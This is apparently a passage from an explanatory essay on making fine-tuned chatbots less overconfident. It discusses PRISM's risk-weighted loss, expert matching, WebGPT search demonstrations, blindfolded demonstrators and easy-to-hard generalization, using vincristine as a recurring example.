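A developer who wants to keep a doubtful sentence can train the model less firmly on it. PRISM, the method by Xu and colleagues at Tencent, gives each sentence a risk between 0 and 1. A sentence inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on, so advice to test the kidneys would be as doubtful as the claim that vincristine damages them. On factual words, PRISM then adds a second term to the loss:

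$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{extra}}, \qquad L_{\text{extra}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t \bigl(-\log(1-p_t)\bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the training word, $N$ is the number of factual words and $\alpha_t$ is the sentence's risk. The extra term lowers $p_t$, which ordinary SFT raises, but only if the training word is already the model's most likely word and would remain so if $p_t$ were reduced in proportion to the risk.

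Suppose the model gives "kidneys" 60% and "nerves" 20%. At a risk of 0.3, "kidneys" would fall to 42% and "nerves" would rise to 29%. "Kidneys" would still be ahead, so PRISM applies the correction. At a risk of 0.5, "nerves" would overtake "kidneys", by 35% to 30%, so PRISM leaves the word to ordinary SFT. At a risk of 1, PRISM can never apply the correction. The method therefore reduces the model's confidence in moderately doubtful statements but does nothing about those it rates as wholly unsupported, which a developer would have to remove some other way.

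Xu and colleagues report better average results on factual tests with several base models and competitive general ability, as long as $\lambda$ stays small. PRISM requires an analysis of every sentence in the training set. Their training answers came from DeepSeek-V3, so it is unknown how PRISM would handle contractors' mistakes. A contractor's note that a subject was outside their field could serve as a risk score, and unlike the base model's assessment, it would give some indication of how well the writer knew the subject.

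### Matching writers to prompts and recording their searches

The simplest method is to let annotators skip prompts on subjects they don't know. This is slow if prompts are sent out at random. If contractors were spread evenly over 20 fields, a prompt would have to be offered to an average of 20 people to find one who accepted it. Sorting prompts by field first avoids the wait, but someone has to do the sorting, and specialists cost more. Contractors also have to recognise what they don't know, and those paid per answer have a reason not to. The best evidence that models benefit when people write mainly about what they know comes from Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. No trial with human writers seems to have measured the effect on a chatbot.

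Developers can also let non-specialists look things up, and record their searches along with their answers. OpenAI did this in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. Demonstrators used the same browser, and OpenAI recorded their searches, the links they followed and the passages they quoted in about 6,000 demonstrations. The model learned to carry out these steps before answering. For a question about the side effects of vincristine, such a recording would teach the model to find a page about the drug and answer from it, whereas an ordinary demonstration would teach it to produce a side effect from memory.

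Recording the search narrows both gaps, because the writer looks up the fact and the training data includes its source. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. However, it sometimes quoted unreliable websites, and references can make a wrong answer look more authoritative. Models that search also need to decline questions they can't answer even with the retrieved documents, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains them to do.

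### Hiding information from the demonstrator

Gao traced unfounded confidence to information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid such information from the demonstrators. People played a maze game in which they could see only their immediate surroundings, while the recordings used for training showed the whole maze. These players had to explore, and needed about 52 steps on average, compared with 29 for players who could see the whole maze. Models trained on either group's games did equally well in the 200 training mazes, but those trained on the blindfolded players' games did better in new mazes. The difference remained when a model was trained on enough ordinary games to match the number of steps, so the longer recordings do not explain the result.

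The researchers then had people steer a robot arm that pushes pegs into holes of the same shape. They trained the robot on square and star-shaped pegs and tested it on two new shapes, after hiding different amounts of the camera picture from the operators:

| What the operator saw | Operator's success | Robot's success with a plus shape | Robot's success with an ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full picture | 100% | 20% | 17% |
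| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| The hole masked out | 100% | 100% | 96% |

An operator who sees the hole turns the peg to fit it, which teaches the robot little about other shapes. One who cannot see it feels for the right position, and that works for any shape. Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the imitator's error. The part of it that comes from seeing too few tasks grows with

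$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks. Cutting $I$ to a quarter lowers this part as much as collecting four times as many tasks. But a blindfold that stops the demonstrator from doing the job well raises another part of the error, as the very strong noise did. Each kind of task needs its own blindfold, and demonstrations take longer.

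Nobody appears to have tried hiding information the model lacks from the people who write example answers for chatbots. Information that comes with the task would be easy to hide. A doctor shown the prompt without the patient's file would have to ask for details, and the model could learn to ask too. What the writer already knows is harder to hide, because an oncologist cannot forget what vincristine does. The nearest equivalent may be to record how a capable person from another field searches for the answer. A contractor who has never heard of the drug could demonstrate this better than the oncologist, who would have no reason to search.

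### Training on problems that people can solve reliably

Developers can avoid much of the problem if they ask people to write only about easy subjects and rely on the model to extend what it learns to hard ones. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2024 with open models of up to 70 billion parameters and questions that ranged from third-grade science to college level. They compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, and measured both on hard questions:

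$$\text{gain recovered} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If a model gets 40% of the hard questions right before training, 60% after training on hard questions and 56% after training on easy ones, training on easy questions has achieved 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. In the experiments, it usually achieved between 70% and 100%. Easy questions could be the better choice when hard ones cost more to label or had more wrong labels, as one would expect of questions the annotators do not master.

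Training on easy material helps with gaps in both the writer's knowledge and the model's, since both are more likely to cover such material. It probably works because the model already has most of the knowledge and needs to learn only how to use it. But the side effects of vincristine, for example, cannot be worked out from easier facts, so a model that lacked them before this training would still lack them afterward. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training only on well-known facts gives models less practice at retrieving facts they have only partly learned.

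Hase and colleagues tested only short answers that are either right or wrong, so their results don't show how training on easy prompts affects tone. A model trained only on easy prompts learns from answers that deserve confidence, and may sound equally sure when it answers hard questions about chemotherapy. Adding hard prompts that the model cannot answer, paired with refusals, might prevent this, and people could write those refusals without knowing the subject.
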